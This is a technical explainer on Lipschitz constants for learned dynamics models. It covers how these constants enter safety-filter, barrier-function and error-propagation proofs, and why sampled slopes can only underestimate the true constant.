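# Lipschitz Constants for Learned Dynamics and Their Estimation

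## Lipschitz constants, learned models and safety filters

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how fast a function's output can change when its input changes. Control engineers rely on it heavily because they can measure how a robot or a vehicle behaves in only finitely many situations, and the constant lets them draw conclusions about the situations in between. Many proofs that a machine with learned software will stay out of danger therefore assume such a constant, and someone has to supply its value.

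Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, a paper on planning robot motions with a learned model, give the definition that suits this purpose. A Lipschitz constant of a function h over a domain Z is any number L such that, for all z₁ and z₂ in Z,

‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ L ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the length of a vector. For a single number, the norm is the absolute value.

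A car that brakes at a constant 5 m/s² needs d(v) = v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. The stopping distances for two speeds v₁ and v₂ differ by (v₁ + v₂)/10 times the difference in speed. If all speeds lie between 0 and 20 m/s, that factor never exceeds 4, so 4 is a Lipschitz constant of d on this domain, and each extra metre per second adds at most four metres to the stopping distance. Any larger number, such as 5 or 400, is also a Lipschitz constant because it bounds the same factor. But 3 is too small, because between 18 and 20 m/s the stopping distance grows from 32.4 to 40 metres, which is 3.8 metres for each metre per second. The smallest Lipschitz constant, here 4, is written L*. Authors often call L* "the Lipschitz constant", which makes it easy to forget that a proof can use any larger number too.

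In the example L* is also the steepest slope of the curve, d′(20) = 4. This is no accident. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out in their survey, L* for a differentiable function on a convex domain equals the largest norm of its gradient (strictly the supremum, since the function may only approach it). A domain is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. For a function with several outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, takes the place of the gradient, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) contains the short proof that the Jacobian norm gives a valid constant. Walk along the segment from b to a and add up the changes on the way:

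h(a) − h(b) = ∫₀¹ Dh(b + s(a − b)) (a − b) ds.

The right-hand side is never longer than the largest Jacobian norm times ‖a − b‖.

This works only if the segment stays inside the domain. On a ring road with a wall across it, let h be the distance driven from the wall, measured along the inner kerb. The gradient of h never exceeds 1, yet h differs by about one lap between two points a metre apart on opposite sides of the wall. The condition matters in practice because the region in which Knuth and colleagues trust their model is a union of balls around data points, which need not be convex.

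### Domain, norm and units

Raising the car's top speed to 30 m/s increases L* from 4 to 6, and without a speed limit there is no finite Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant is therefore incomplete without a stated domain. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the usual result that a function with a finite constant in some neighbourhood of every point also has one on any compact (closed and bounded) domain, but this result does not determine the constant's size.

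Some systems fail even the local condition. If the state jumps, two almost identical inputs can lead to outputs far apart, and the ratio of the output difference to the input difference has no upper limit. This happens with a reset in the dynamics in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), which studies world models written as program code, and no finite L makes the paper's certificate apply there. Contacts, such as a wheel striking a kerb, can make the constant of the dynamics high, as *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out. It adds that researchers understand little about the continuity of world models whose state is a learned encoding.

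A global constant covers every pair of points in the stated domain, while a local one covers only pairs within a smaller region around some point. For the braking car, the global constant is 4, but a local constant of 1.2 is enough between 4 and 6 m/s. Local constants are useful because they are smaller, but they may no longer hold once the system leaves the region. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) therefore recomputes its local constants at every time step by slightly changing each component of the state and evaluating the dynamics again. Each change measures the slope at one point in one direction, so this method only approximates a local constant and can miss a steeper slope nearby.

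L* also depends on the choice of norm. For the function that adds its two inputs a and b, L* is √2 with the Euclidean norm on the input, 2 with the norm max(|a|, |b|), and 1 with the norm |a| + |b|. Luo and colleagues therefore write the constant with two indices, one for the input norm and one for the output norm.

The choice of units also affects the constant. The car's 4 metres for each metre per second become 1.11 metres for each kilometre per hour, which is harmless as long as everyone converts. Units cause trouble when a state mixes quantities such as position and velocity. The Euclidean norm adds the square of a position in metres to the square of a velocity in metres per second, so measuring the position in centimetres instead changes its weight relative to the velocity. A weighted norm makes the choice of relative weight explicit.

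Another remedy is to specify several constants instead of one. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control* (Strong, Surya et al., 2026) uses one constant for changes in the state and another for changes in the control, or matrices in which each entry bounds how strongly one input component can affect one output component. On a simple linear system with 50 random data points, its controller reached an average cost of 3.11 with the matrices and 4.10 with the two constants, where the optimum was 2.96. The comparison somewhat favors the matrices, because for this system they contain the whole model except for the sign of each entry.

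### The true dynamics, the learned model and the filter

A small delivery robot drives down a corridor towards a wall. Its state consists of its position and velocity, and its control is the acceleration that the onboard computer commands. Every tenth of a second, the computer picks a control and the robot moves to a new state. The true dynamics, f, map the current state and control to the next state. Nobody has a formula for f, which depends on the floor, the tyres and the load. Engineers instead record transitions and use them to fit a learned model, g, that approximates f. This model is often a neural network.

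The model error, f − g, is a function of state and control that gives the difference between the robot's actual next state and the one the model predicted. Knuth and colleagues, whose notation this is, assume that f is deterministic. Without this assumption, the same state and control could lead to two different next states, so the output could change with no change in the input, and no finite L would satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

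Each of the three functions has its own smallest constant. Adding a valid constant for f to a valid one for g gives a valid constant for f − g. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) builds its error bound this way. The sum may be far larger than necessary, because a good model rises and falls with the true dynamics, so f and g can both be steep while their difference is almost flat. Knuth and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the learned model is a straight line and the error has a constant of only 0.1919 on the interval from −1 to 2, though they note that it can be larger outside that interval.

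The error f − g can be large even when its Lipschitz constant is small. Suppose the model places the robot 10 centimetres too far ahead, whatever the state and the control. Then f − g never changes, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 0, but every prediction is wrong by 10 centimetres. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) deals with this situation for a vehicle that moves in the plane. Disturbances that simply add to position and velocity do not affect the Lipschitz constant, and they enter the bound through a separate term for the error at the data points. A proof needs both the error at recorded points and a constant that limits how much the error can grow between a recorded point and an unrecorded one.

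A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe it as monitoring the controller's command and modifying it only when necessary to preserve safety. Their formal definition requires that the filtered system, started from any state in a prescribed set, remain in the safe set for all future time. Safety filters appeal to people who work with learned controllers because, as Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues observe in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, such controllers rarely come with strict guarantees.

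The delivery robot illustrates model predictive shielding, one of the designs that Kim and colleagues review. The filter has a backup manoeuvre, here full braking. Whenever the controller proposes an acceleration, the filter simulates the robot applying it for one interval and then braking. If the simulated robot stops without touching the wall, the filter allows the command. Otherwise the robot brakes immediately. This reasoning is sound if the simulator uses the true dynamics, but a learned model introduces error into the simulated path. The filter must therefore keep a margin at least as large as that error could be, and the Lipschitz constant helps to set it.

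The bound used to set the margin has to hold for every state and control to which the proof applies it. The set of these states and controls is the guarantee domain. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls it the certification domain, and its method does not certify a plan once the predicted states and controls leave it.

### Too large and too small

The declared constant is the value of L used in the proof, whatever its source. Suppose the learned model predicts that the robot's next state will lie 0.30 inside the boundary of the states from which braking still works, measured in the chosen norm. The nearest recorded transition is 0.4 away, and the model's error there was 0.05. With a declared constant of 0.5, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, so the filter lets the command through. With a declared constant of 1, the bound is 0.45, which exceeds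 the 0.30 margin, so the robot brakes.

If L* for the model error is 0.5 and the declared value is 1, the robot loses some time. Declaring 0.5 when L* is 1 makes the filter pass the command based on a false bound. The actual error could be as large as 0.45, and the robot could reach a state from which it can no longer stop.

A number above L* is still a Lipschitz constant, so each step of the proof holds and only the margin grows. If the number is below L*, the proof has a false premise and no longer gives any reason to think the robot will avoid the wall, although it still may if the error happens to be small wherever it drives. Knuth and colleagues state this condition in their theorems, which hold only if each constant they use is an overestimate. Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied a constant that was too small, and their method certified a plan that ran into an obstacle.

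Strong and colleagues tested how overestimating the bounds affects a controller's performance. On the same linear system, where they knew the correct bounds exactly, they multiplied them by 2 and by 4 and recomputed the controller from 500 data points. The average cost rose by 4 to 34% with doubled bounds and by 10 to 61% with quadrupled ones, depending on how they had collected the data. They did not test bounds that were too small, noting only that these break the guarantee. Their controller minimises a cost and does not filter commands, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a filter would step in, but they suggest that a moderate overestimate is tolerable on a small problem.

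That is less clear for larger ones. Strong and colleagues warn that with a single constant, the set of possible behaviours can become prohibitively large in high dimensions. Knuth and colleagues' procedure for choosing a trusted region fails once the estimated constant of the model error reaches 1. Designers therefore have a constant temptation to declare a smaller value. A filter that brakes too often is a nuisance from the first day, but a value that is too small may go unnoticed for a long time.

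### Four numbers with the same name

Papers use the letter L, and the words "Lipschitz constant", for numbers of very different standing.

Some Lipschitz constants are assumed. *Convex computation of cost bounds for data-driven nonlinear optimal control* (2026) takes an upper bound on the constant of the unknown part of the system as given, and derives results that get worse in proportion to that bound. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) considers the case where constants are known for the difference between the true and learned dynamics, and states that the resulting guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself". This is a legitimate form of theorem, but whoever applies it has to find the constant.

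Other values are estimated from data using sampled slopes. A sampled slope is the difference between two observed outputs divided by the difference between their inputs. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) searches recorded trajectories for pairs with nearly equal states and different controls, and uses the largest slope among them as the Lipschitz constant with respect to the control. Such an estimate can be lower than L*, and for the braking car it always is, because any two different speeds between 0 and 20 m/s give a slope of less than 4.

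The heating paper also contains a third kind of number, a certified upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. It computes this bound for the network that chooses the controls, using LipSDP, an optimisation method that derives a provable bound from the network's weights. Such a proof is possible because the weights are known. The bound applies only to that network. Similarly, a certified bound on a learned model g would provide no information about f. Any guarantee in the heating paper that relies on both the certified bound and the estimated constant can be no more reliable than the estimate.

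Finally, known physics can be used to bound the Lipschitz constant of the true system. For a simulated lunar lander, Strong and colleagues differentiate the equations of motion and bound each entry of the Jacobian. With a mass of 1, a main thrust of at most 9 and side thrusts of at most 3, one radian of tilt can change the horizontal or vertical acceleration by at most 12. Such a bound is valid as long as the equations and parameter ranges describe the true system, as they do by construction in a simulation.

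Huang and colleagues accept a constant for the model error only if it follows either from equations with bounded parameters or from a certified bound on a model of the error, together with an independent bound on what that model leaves out. They treat slopes between sampled points only as candidates, which more data can refute but never confirm.

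## Where the constant enters a safety proof

Safety proofs use Lipschitz constants in several places, each requiring the constant of a particular function, and it is easy to supply an accurate constant for the wrong function. To extend a measured error of the learned model g to situations outside the recorded data, an engineer needs a constant of f − g. Verifying a safety condition by checking finitely many states requires constants for every function in the condition, including the dynamics. When a filter simulates several steps ahead, the constant of g bounds how fast errors accumulate.

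### From recorded transitions to unseen ones

Let z be a combination of state and control that the robot has never tried, and z̄ a recorded one. Knuth and colleagues bound the model error at z by adding and subtracting the error at z̄:

f(z) − g(z) = [(f − g)(z) − (f − g)(z̄)] + (f − g)(z̄).

The bracket is the difference between two values of the same function, so its length is at most L‖z − z̄‖ if L is a Lipschitz constant of f − g. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, which gives

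‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z̄‖ + ‖f(z̄) − g(z̄)‖.

Engineers know the last term, because they recorded f(z̄) and can compute g(z̄).

Many proofs use a single number for the whole guarantee domain. Every point of the domain lies within the covering radius b of some data point, and no data point has an error above the largest recorded one, e. The model error therefore never exceeds

ε = L·b + e.

In Knuth and colleagues' one-dimensional example, L is 0.1919, the covering radius is 0.3633 and the largest recorded error, e, is 0.1161, so ε is about 0.186. More than 60% of ε comes from e. Extra data between the existing points could remove at most 0.07, and only a better-fitting model would reduce the rest.

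The formula combines the widest gap in the data with the largest recorded error, although the two may lie far apart. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, keep a separate bound for each point instead. Since the inequality holds for every data point z_i, with its own error e_i, they take the smallest value that any of them gives:

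‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ min_i ( L‖z − z_i‖ + e_i ).

The nearest data point does not always give the smallest bound. With L = 0.5, a point at distance 0.1 with an error of 0.2 gives 0.25, while a point at distance 0.3 with an error of 0.02 gives 0.17. Chou and colleagues prefer this finer bound to a uniform one, which must cover the large errors far from the data and can make the safety margins so wide that no plan fits between the obstacles.

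Taking the minimum over all data points requires slightly more of L. The domain in that paper is again a union of balls, which need not be convex. A bound on the Jacobian norm of f − g over the domain guarantees the Lipschitz inequality between a point and the centre of its own ball, but not between the point and the centre of another ball if the segment joining them leaves the domain. Deriving L from Jacobians therefore requires either leaving such pairs out of the minimum or bounding the Jacobian on a larger convex set.

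These bounds hold only inside the guarantee domain, so the proof must also show that the system stays there. Knuth and colleagues' planner ensures this by aiming only for states at least ε inside the domain's boundary, since the real next state is at most ε away from the predicted one.

### Upper and lower envelopes

So far the recorded next states were exact, but real sensors add error. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, handled this case without first choosing a parametric model. They consider a function with a single output and assume given bounds on its gradient and on the measurement error, with the error bound written η below. On a convex domain, the gradient bound is a Lipschitz constant L_f of the true dynamics.

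Suppose a sensor reads y_i at the input z_i. The true value there is at most y_i + η, and at a distance d from z_i it can be higher by at most L_f·d. Each reading therefore puts a ceiling on the function, lowest at z_i and rising in all directions like a cone. The function lies below all of these ceilings and, by the same argument, above all the corresponding floors:

upper(z) = min_i ( y_i + η + L_f‖z − z_i‖ ),

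lower(z) = max_i ( y_i − η − L_f‖z − z_i‖ ).

If L_f = 1, η = 0.1 and the readings are 2.0 at z = 0 and 2.6 at z = 1, then at z = 0.5 the first reading allows values from 1.4 to 2.6, and the second allows values from 2.0 to 3.2. Only values from 2.0 to 2.6 are consistent with both.

Milanese and Novara proved that these envelopes are the tightest possible. For any value strictly between them, some function satisfies both assumptions, agrees with every reading and takes that value at z, so only new data or further knowledge about the system can narrow the range. The midpoint of the envelopes is also the prediction with the smallest worst-case error. Huang's doctoral thesis, *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (2023), gives an error bound for this midpoint that resembles L·b + e. If every point lies within b of a data point and the declared L exceeds L*, the midpoint is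 wrong by at most (L* + L)·b + 2η. Denser data shrink only the first term.

The same formulas give envelopes for the error f − g of a learned model g if the engineer subtracts the prediction g(z_i) from each reading y_i and replaces L_f with a Lipschitz constant of f − g. For a good model this constant can be much smaller than L_f, and the envelopes are then much narrower.

The envelopes can also expose a false assumption. With L_f = 0.3 in the example, the first reading implies a value of at most 2.4 at z = 1, while the second implies at least 2.5. No function can satisfy both, so either the constant or the noise bound is wrong. With η = 0.1, every constant below 0.4 leads to this contradiction. Larger constants do not, but Milanese and Novara point out that future data may still refute assumptions that agree with all present data.

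*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a machine that must collect its data without ever violating a constraint. The method starts with a set of possible next states for each state and control. The machine records transitions in the zone where safety is already certain, and the algorithm then deletes every candidate next state that no function with Lipschitz constant L could produce while staying within the remaining sets. Smaller sets make more controls provably safe, so the zone grows and the machine can collect more data. Finding all the deletable candidates is intractable in general, so the practical version deletes only those that meet a sufficient condition, which is safe but leaves the sets larger than necessary. L must be at least the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, or the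 algorithm may delete the true next state.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a safe zone can only grow under some continuity assumption, because data from inside the zone must be used to rule out dangerous behaviour outside it. They are right that some assumption must connect the two regions, but it need not be a Lipschitz constant. A physical formula with a few unknown parameters would also connect them.

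### Checking a condition on a grid

Bounds on a single step do not yet show that a system stays safe indefinitely. For this, control engineers often use a barrier function, a function B of the state that is positive on all unsafe states. The states with B ≤ 0 form a candidate safe set. If every step from this set ends in it again, the system never reaches an unsafe state. A sufficient condition is

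B(F(x)) ≤ (1 − α) B(x) for every x in the set,

where F(x) = f(x, π(x)) is the next state when a controller π chooses the control, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the next state only has to lie in the set. A smaller α is stricter and makes the system approach the boundary gradually.

A computer can test the condition B(F(x)) ≤ (1 − α)B(x) at only finitely many states in the set. Let c(x) = B(F(x)) − (1 − α)B(x), so that the condition is c(x) ≤ 0. Suppose that c is at most −δ at every grid point, that every state in the set lies within τ of a grid point, and that L_c is a Lipschitz constant of c. Then c is at most −δ + L_c·τ throughout the set, so the condition holds everywhere in it if the margin δ is at least L_c·τ.

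The constant L_c follows from those of the barrier and the dynamics. If the state moves by τ, the next state moves by at most L_F·τ, and B(F(x)) changes by at most L_B·L_F·τ. The term (1 − α)B(x) changes by at most (1 − α)L_B·τ. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, add the two contributions and obtain

L_c = L_B·L_F + (1 − α)L_B.

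Here L_F is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, where changing the state also changes the control. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) derives it for the 1-norm. When the state moves by τ, the control moves by at most L_π·τ, so the input to f moves by at most (1 + L_π)τ and L_F = L_f(1 + L_π) is a valid constant. For the Euclidean norm, the factor is √(1 + L_π²). The paper's condition requires a Lyapunov function V, which resembles an energy, to decrease at every step until the system comes to rest. The corresponding constant is L_V·L_f(1 + L_π) + L_V, the same expression with V in place of B and α = 0.

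The designer can bound the constants of the barrier and the controller from their formulas or network weights, but not L_f, the constant of the unknown dynamics. A learned model g lets the designer avoid bounding L_f. Since f(x, u) and g(x, u) are at most ε apart, B differs by at most L_B·ε between them. The designer can therefore run the grid check on g, with L_c computed from the constant of g, and require the margin L_B·ε + L_c·τ. Refining this grid takes only computing time, whereas each new value of f requires an experiment. The unknown dynamics then enter the proof only through ε, which depends on the constant of f − g. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the model error similarly, multiplying L_V by an uncertainty from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error estimate with each prediction. However, they keep L_f in the grid margin.

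The number of points a grid check needs rises steeply with the state dimension n. The points farthest from a regular grid are the cell centres, which lie half a cell diagonal from the nearest grid points. Mulagaleti and Del Prete therefore set the spacing to 2τ/√n to reach a covering radius of τ. For a cube with sides of length 2, this spacing gives the following numbers of grid points.

| State dimensions | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 |
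|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 841 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2,560,000 |
| 6 | 244,140,625 | 13,841,287,201 |

If the margin δ is fixed, doubling L_c halves the permitted τ. Declaring a constant twice as large as necessary therefore multiplies the number of points by the factor in the last column, which is almost four in two dimensions and more than fifty in six. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their check scales poorly and suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems.

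Even a two-dimensional system can require many samples. In Mulagaleti and Del Prete's example, the barrier has a Lipschitz constant of 1.6854 and the closed loop has one of 1.4325. For α = 0.4, L_c is then about 3.43, so a margin of 0.01 allows a covering radius of only about 0.003. Checking the whole set at a single resolution would take 2,788,210 samples. To reduce this number, they test the condition with α = 0.2 at the samples, which is stricter than the condition with α = 0.4 that they want to prove for all other states. The difference between the two conditions is 0.2·|B(x)|, which adds to the margin and grows towards the interior of the set, where B is far below zero. They divide the set into 32 layers by the value of B, sample the inner layers more coarsely, and need 273,676 samples, about a tenth as many.

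*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) works directly with recorded transitions. It divides a two-dimensional state space into triangles (simplices in higher dimensions) with recorded states at the corners, and uses a barrier that is linear on each triangle. If c is the longest side of a triangle and β bounds the slope of the barrier, the condition must hold at the corners with a margin of β·L_f·c. The margin has no (1 − α)L_B term because the barrier's value at any point in a triangle is exactly a weighted average of its values at the corners. The triangles can be small where the condition is tight and large elsewhere.

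For one test system, on a square with sides of length 2, the paper uses a Lipschitz constant of 4.05 and 10,201 transitions on a grid with a spacing of 0.02. If each grid cell is cut along its diagonal, c is 0.028 and the margin is about 0.11β. B is zero on the boundary of the safe set, and from there the next state must have a B of less than −0.11β. Since B changes by at most β per unit of distance, that next state lies at least 0.11 inside the boundary. As the paper notes, the method can therefore only find sets whose boundary states all move inwards. It cannot certify a set if the system circles along its edge forever, even though the system is safe there.

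### Errors over several steps

A filter that simulates a braking manoeuvre predicts many steps in a row. After the first step, the real robot and the simulated one are in slightly different states, so the second prediction already starts from the wrong place. Let E(k) be the distance between the real state x and the predicted state x̂ after k steps, when both receive the same controls. Adding and subtracting g(x, u) gives

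‖f(x, u) − g(x̂, u)‖ ≤ ‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ + ‖g(x, u) − g(x̂, u)‖.

The first term on the right is a model error and is at most ε. The second compares two predictions of the same model and is at most L_g·E(k), where L_g is a Lipschitz constant of g with respect to the state. Hence

E(k + 1) ≤ L_g·E(k) + ε.

If the simulation starts from the robot's true state, E(0) is zero and

E(k) ≤ ε(1 + L_g + L_g² + … + L_g^(k−1)).

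Suppose the delivery robot's model error has Lipschitz constant L = 0.8, the covering radius is b = 0.05 and the largest recorded error is e = 0.01. Then ε = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05. With L_g = 1.1, the prediction is off by at most 0.05 after one step, 1.1 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.105 after two, 0.31 after five and about 0.80 after ten. The robot makes ten steps per second, so a filter that simulates one second of braking must allow for an error of about 0.80 at the end, sixteen times the allowance for a single step.

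With L_g = 1, the bound would grow by 0.05 at each step and reach 0.50 after ten steps. With L_g = 0.9, it would never exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.50, however long the simulation ran. If L_g were greater than 1, the bound would grow exponentially. With L_g = 1.1, it would reach 2.86 after twenty steps.

The Lipschitz constant of the model error only scales ε, but L_g is raised to a power, so a loose estimate of L_g increases the bound far more. If an engineer could only certify that L_g is at most 2.2, twice the value in the example, the ten-step bound would rise from 0.80 to about 111, which is still valid but too large to be useful in a corridor.

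Adding and subtracting f(x̂, u) instead of g(x, u) gives a similar recursion, E(k + 1) ≤ L_f·E(k) + ε. This version uses the model error only at the predicted states, which are available to the filter, but it requires L_f, a Lipschitz constant of the unknown dynamics. Engineers can certify L_g from the network's weights, but the version with L_g uses the model error at the real states, which are not available in advance. The filter can instead check that the whole ball of radius E(k) around each predicted state, paired with the control it will apply, lies in the guarantee domain.

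Both recursions assume that the controls do not react to the error, as when the robot simply brakes fully. A feedback controller corrects deviations as they arise and can keep them from growing. Chou and colleagues train such a controller together with the model. They work in continuous time, where f and g give the rate at which the state changes, and their controller makes deviations from the plan shrink at a rate λ as long as the model is exact. The model error pushes the other way. In the simplest case, where they measure deviations by the Euclidean distance s, their inequalities reduce to

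ds/dt ≤ −λs + (model error at the real state).

Only the planned state is known beforehand. Let m be the bound on the model error there. The real state is s away, and the feedback changes the control by at most κs for some number κ, so the model error at the real state is at most m + L(1 + κ)s. Substituting this gives

ds/dt ≤ −(λ − L(1 + κ))s + m.

If L(1 + κ) is smaller than λ and m stays constant, the bound on the deviation levels off at m/(λ − L(1 + κ)) or below. If L(1 + κ) is larger than λ, the bound grows without limit, even though the controller stabilises the learned model. A more aggressive controller raises λ but tends to raise κ too, so stronger feedback may not help.

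### How papers state the premise

Each of these derivations takes only a few lines, but none gives the constant of an unknown function, so authors have to assume it. Milanese and Novara suggested choosing the gradient bound using either a neural network fitted to the data or gradient estimates taken directly from the data. Nearly two decades later, Huang still called the dependence on a known constant one of the main practical drawbacks of such methods.

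Berkenkamp and colleagues write that learning safely is impossible in general without further assumptions, because in a discontinuous system a slight change of the controller can lead to drastically different behaviour. They therefore assume that both the known and unknown parts of the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which they call a typical assumption in control. To analyse exploration, they also assume a bound on the norm of the unknown part in a function space associated with the Gaussian process. This bound implies a Lipschitz constant, but someone has to know the bound in advance, which is no easier than knowing the constant.

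The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum, with a conservative estimate of the controller network's Lipschitz constant and local constants for the Lyapunov function. The pendulum never fell. But the confidence intervals were narrower than those in the theory, so the stated probability applies to each state separately rather than to all states at once. The experiment shows that the method can work with these settings, but it does not test the premise.

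In their barrier paper, Strong and colleagues assume a "known (but not necessarily tight)" Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. They consider this reasonable because many methods can estimate the constant from data. But an estimate may fall below L*, so this justification is too weak to support the word "deterministic" in their title.

The constant used in the example, 4.05, happens to be valid. The test system is x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ − 0.7x₂² and x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂³ + x₁x₂, with both variables between −1 and 1. The norm of its Jacobian is largest at the two corners with x₁ = 1, where it is about 4.03, just below 4.05. Verifying this takes a few minutes but requires the equations, and the method is meant for situations where only the transitions, here 10,201 of them, are available.

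Mulagaleti and Del Prete leave a wider gap between what their theorem requires and what they compute. The theorem needs upper bounds on the smallest Lipschitz constants of the barrier and the closed loop. For the barrier, a neural network, they refer to established methods. For the closed loop, they suggest sampling many pairs of states and taking the largest slope, which they correctly call a lower bound. They also suggest combining a bound for the controller, if one is available, with a bound for the dynamics. They leave the study of such methods outside the paper's scope and present the values in their example, 1.4325 and 1.6854, as estimates. The certification algorithm divides by the closed-loop constant to decide how far apart the samples may be, so a sampled estimate below L* can allow them to be too far apart. In this example, they could have derived a valid bound from the system's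 equations and the controller's weights, both of which they know.

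## Why samples alone give only a lower bound

The largest slope in a set of recorded transitions is the most obvious estimate of L*. Without measurement noise, it never exceeds L*, because ‖h(z_i) − h(z_j)‖ ≤ L*‖z_i − z_j‖ holds by definition for every two points of the domain, and the slope is the left side divided by the distance ‖z_i − z_j‖. Adding data keeps the old pairs, so the largest slope can increase but never decrease.

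For the braking car, the slope between two speeds v₁ and v₂ is (v₁ + v₂)/10. Measuring the stopping distance every 5 m/s from 0 to 20 m/s gives a largest slope of (15 + 20)/10 = 3.5. Measuring every 1 m/s gives 3.9, and every 0.1 m/s gives 3.99, both below L*, which is 4.

Dense data bring the largest slope close to L* for every Lipschitz function, but how dense they must be depends on the function. Take two points at a distance D whose slope s is close to L*. If the covering radius b is less than D/2, each of them has a different data point within b. Moving from the two points to these data points changes each output by at most L*·b and lengthens the distance by at most 2b, so the data contain a slope of at least

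(sD − 2L*·b) / (D + 2b).

This bound tends to s as b shrinks. However, a covering radius of D/10 guarantees only about two thirds of L*, and D is unknown when the function is unknown. If the function is steep only across a distance of 0.01, b must be well below 0.01 to guarantee that the samples reveal the steepness.

With noise, sampled slopes can also be too high. If each reading may be off by 0.1, two readings of a constant function taken 0.01 apart can differ by 0.2, a slope of 20. The estimate is still not an upper bound, because the overshoot depends on the noise and on how close the readings are. Subtracting twice the noise bound from the output difference before dividing gives a valid lower bound again. Huang and colleagues check declared constants against this bound, which is 0.4 for the two readings in the envelope example.

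### A bump between the data points

Suppose engineers have any finite number of exact recordings of a function h, and let c be a point with no recording within a distance r. Add to one output of h a cone-shaped bump,

φ(z) = a · max(0, 1 − ‖z − c‖/r).

The bump has height a at c and falls to zero at distance r. It is zero at every data point, so h and h + φ produce the same recordings. Between c and the edge of the bump, φ changes by a while h changes by at most L_h·r, where L_h is a Lipschitz constant of h. The smallest Lipschitz constant of h + φ is therefore at least a/r − L_h. With L_h = 1 and r = 0.1, a bump of height 1.2 makes this constant at least 11, and taller bumps can make it arbitrarily large. A method that uses only the data returns the same estimate for all these functions, so its estimate is too small for most of them.

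Rounding off the tip and the edge of the cone makes the bump infinitely differentiable, so assuming that the function is smooth does not help without a numerical bound on its derivatives. Limiting the bump's height does not limit L* either, because a bump 0.01 high with a radius of 0.0001 has a slope of 100. Such a bump would hardly affect a robot, since it shifts the next state by at most 0.01. Tall bumps are dangerous, and the data do not exclude them either.

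Choosing the measurement points cleverly does not help either. In *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) study algorithms that search for the maximum of an unknown function, using earlier evaluations and possibly randomness to choose each new point. They prove that for any such algorithm, any number of evaluations and any amount C, there is a Lipschitz function on which the algorithm very probably misses the maximum value by at least C.

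The same reasoning applies to estimates of L*. Suppose an estimator makes n evaluations of the zero function, and the domain is divided into more than n/δ cells for some small probability δ. The evaluations fall into at most n cells, so at least one cell has a probability below δ of containing an evaluation. A second function is zero except for a bump in that cell, and the bump is steeper than almost any estimate returned for the zero function. Unless an evaluation lands in the cell, the estimator receives only zeros and behaves as before, so its estimate for the second function is almost certainly too low. A procedure that gave a 95% upper confidence bound for every Lipschitz function would therefore have to return infinity at least 95% of the time on a constant function.

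Authors who need the constant often acknowledge this. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) calls a guaranteed upper bound on a function's smoothness "intractable without invoking further regularity assumptions" and approximates the constant from data. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which certifies the stability of networks of unknown systems, proves that its estimate reaches the true constant only in the limit. The paper argues that this is not overly restrictive because three of the four Lipschitz constants in its certificate can be derived analytically. But, as with the heating controller, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimated constant.

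### How easily samples miss a steep patch

In practice, a wet stretch of floor can have the same effect as the bump. Suppose the delivery robot's corridor is 100 metres long, one metre of it is wet, and the model error is constant everywhere else. If the engineers record transitions at 100 positions drawn uniformly at random, the probability that all of them miss the wet metre is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they all miss it, every sampled slope of the model error is zero. To reduce this probability to 1%, the engineers would need 459 positions.

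A single reading on the wet stretch may not be enough, because the nearest other reading may be several metres away on dry floor, and dividing by this longer distance lowers the estimated slope. The probability that fewer than two of the 100 positions fall on the wet metre is about 74%.

In higher dimensions, samples can miss a much wider patch. With six state and control variables, a patch one tenth as wide as the domain in each direction fills 0.1⁶, or one millionth, of the volume. A million uniform samples have about a 37% chance of missing it, as 100 samples do of missing the wet metre. A cube that fills 1% of the domain is 46% as wide as the domain in every direction. A machine crossing the domain can therefore be much more likely to pass through a patch than the patch's volume suggests.

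A regular grid does not depend on chance, but it needs as many points. Ten points per axis, again a million in total, put at least one point in every patch of this width. Doubling the number per axis puts several points in each patch but takes 64 million points.

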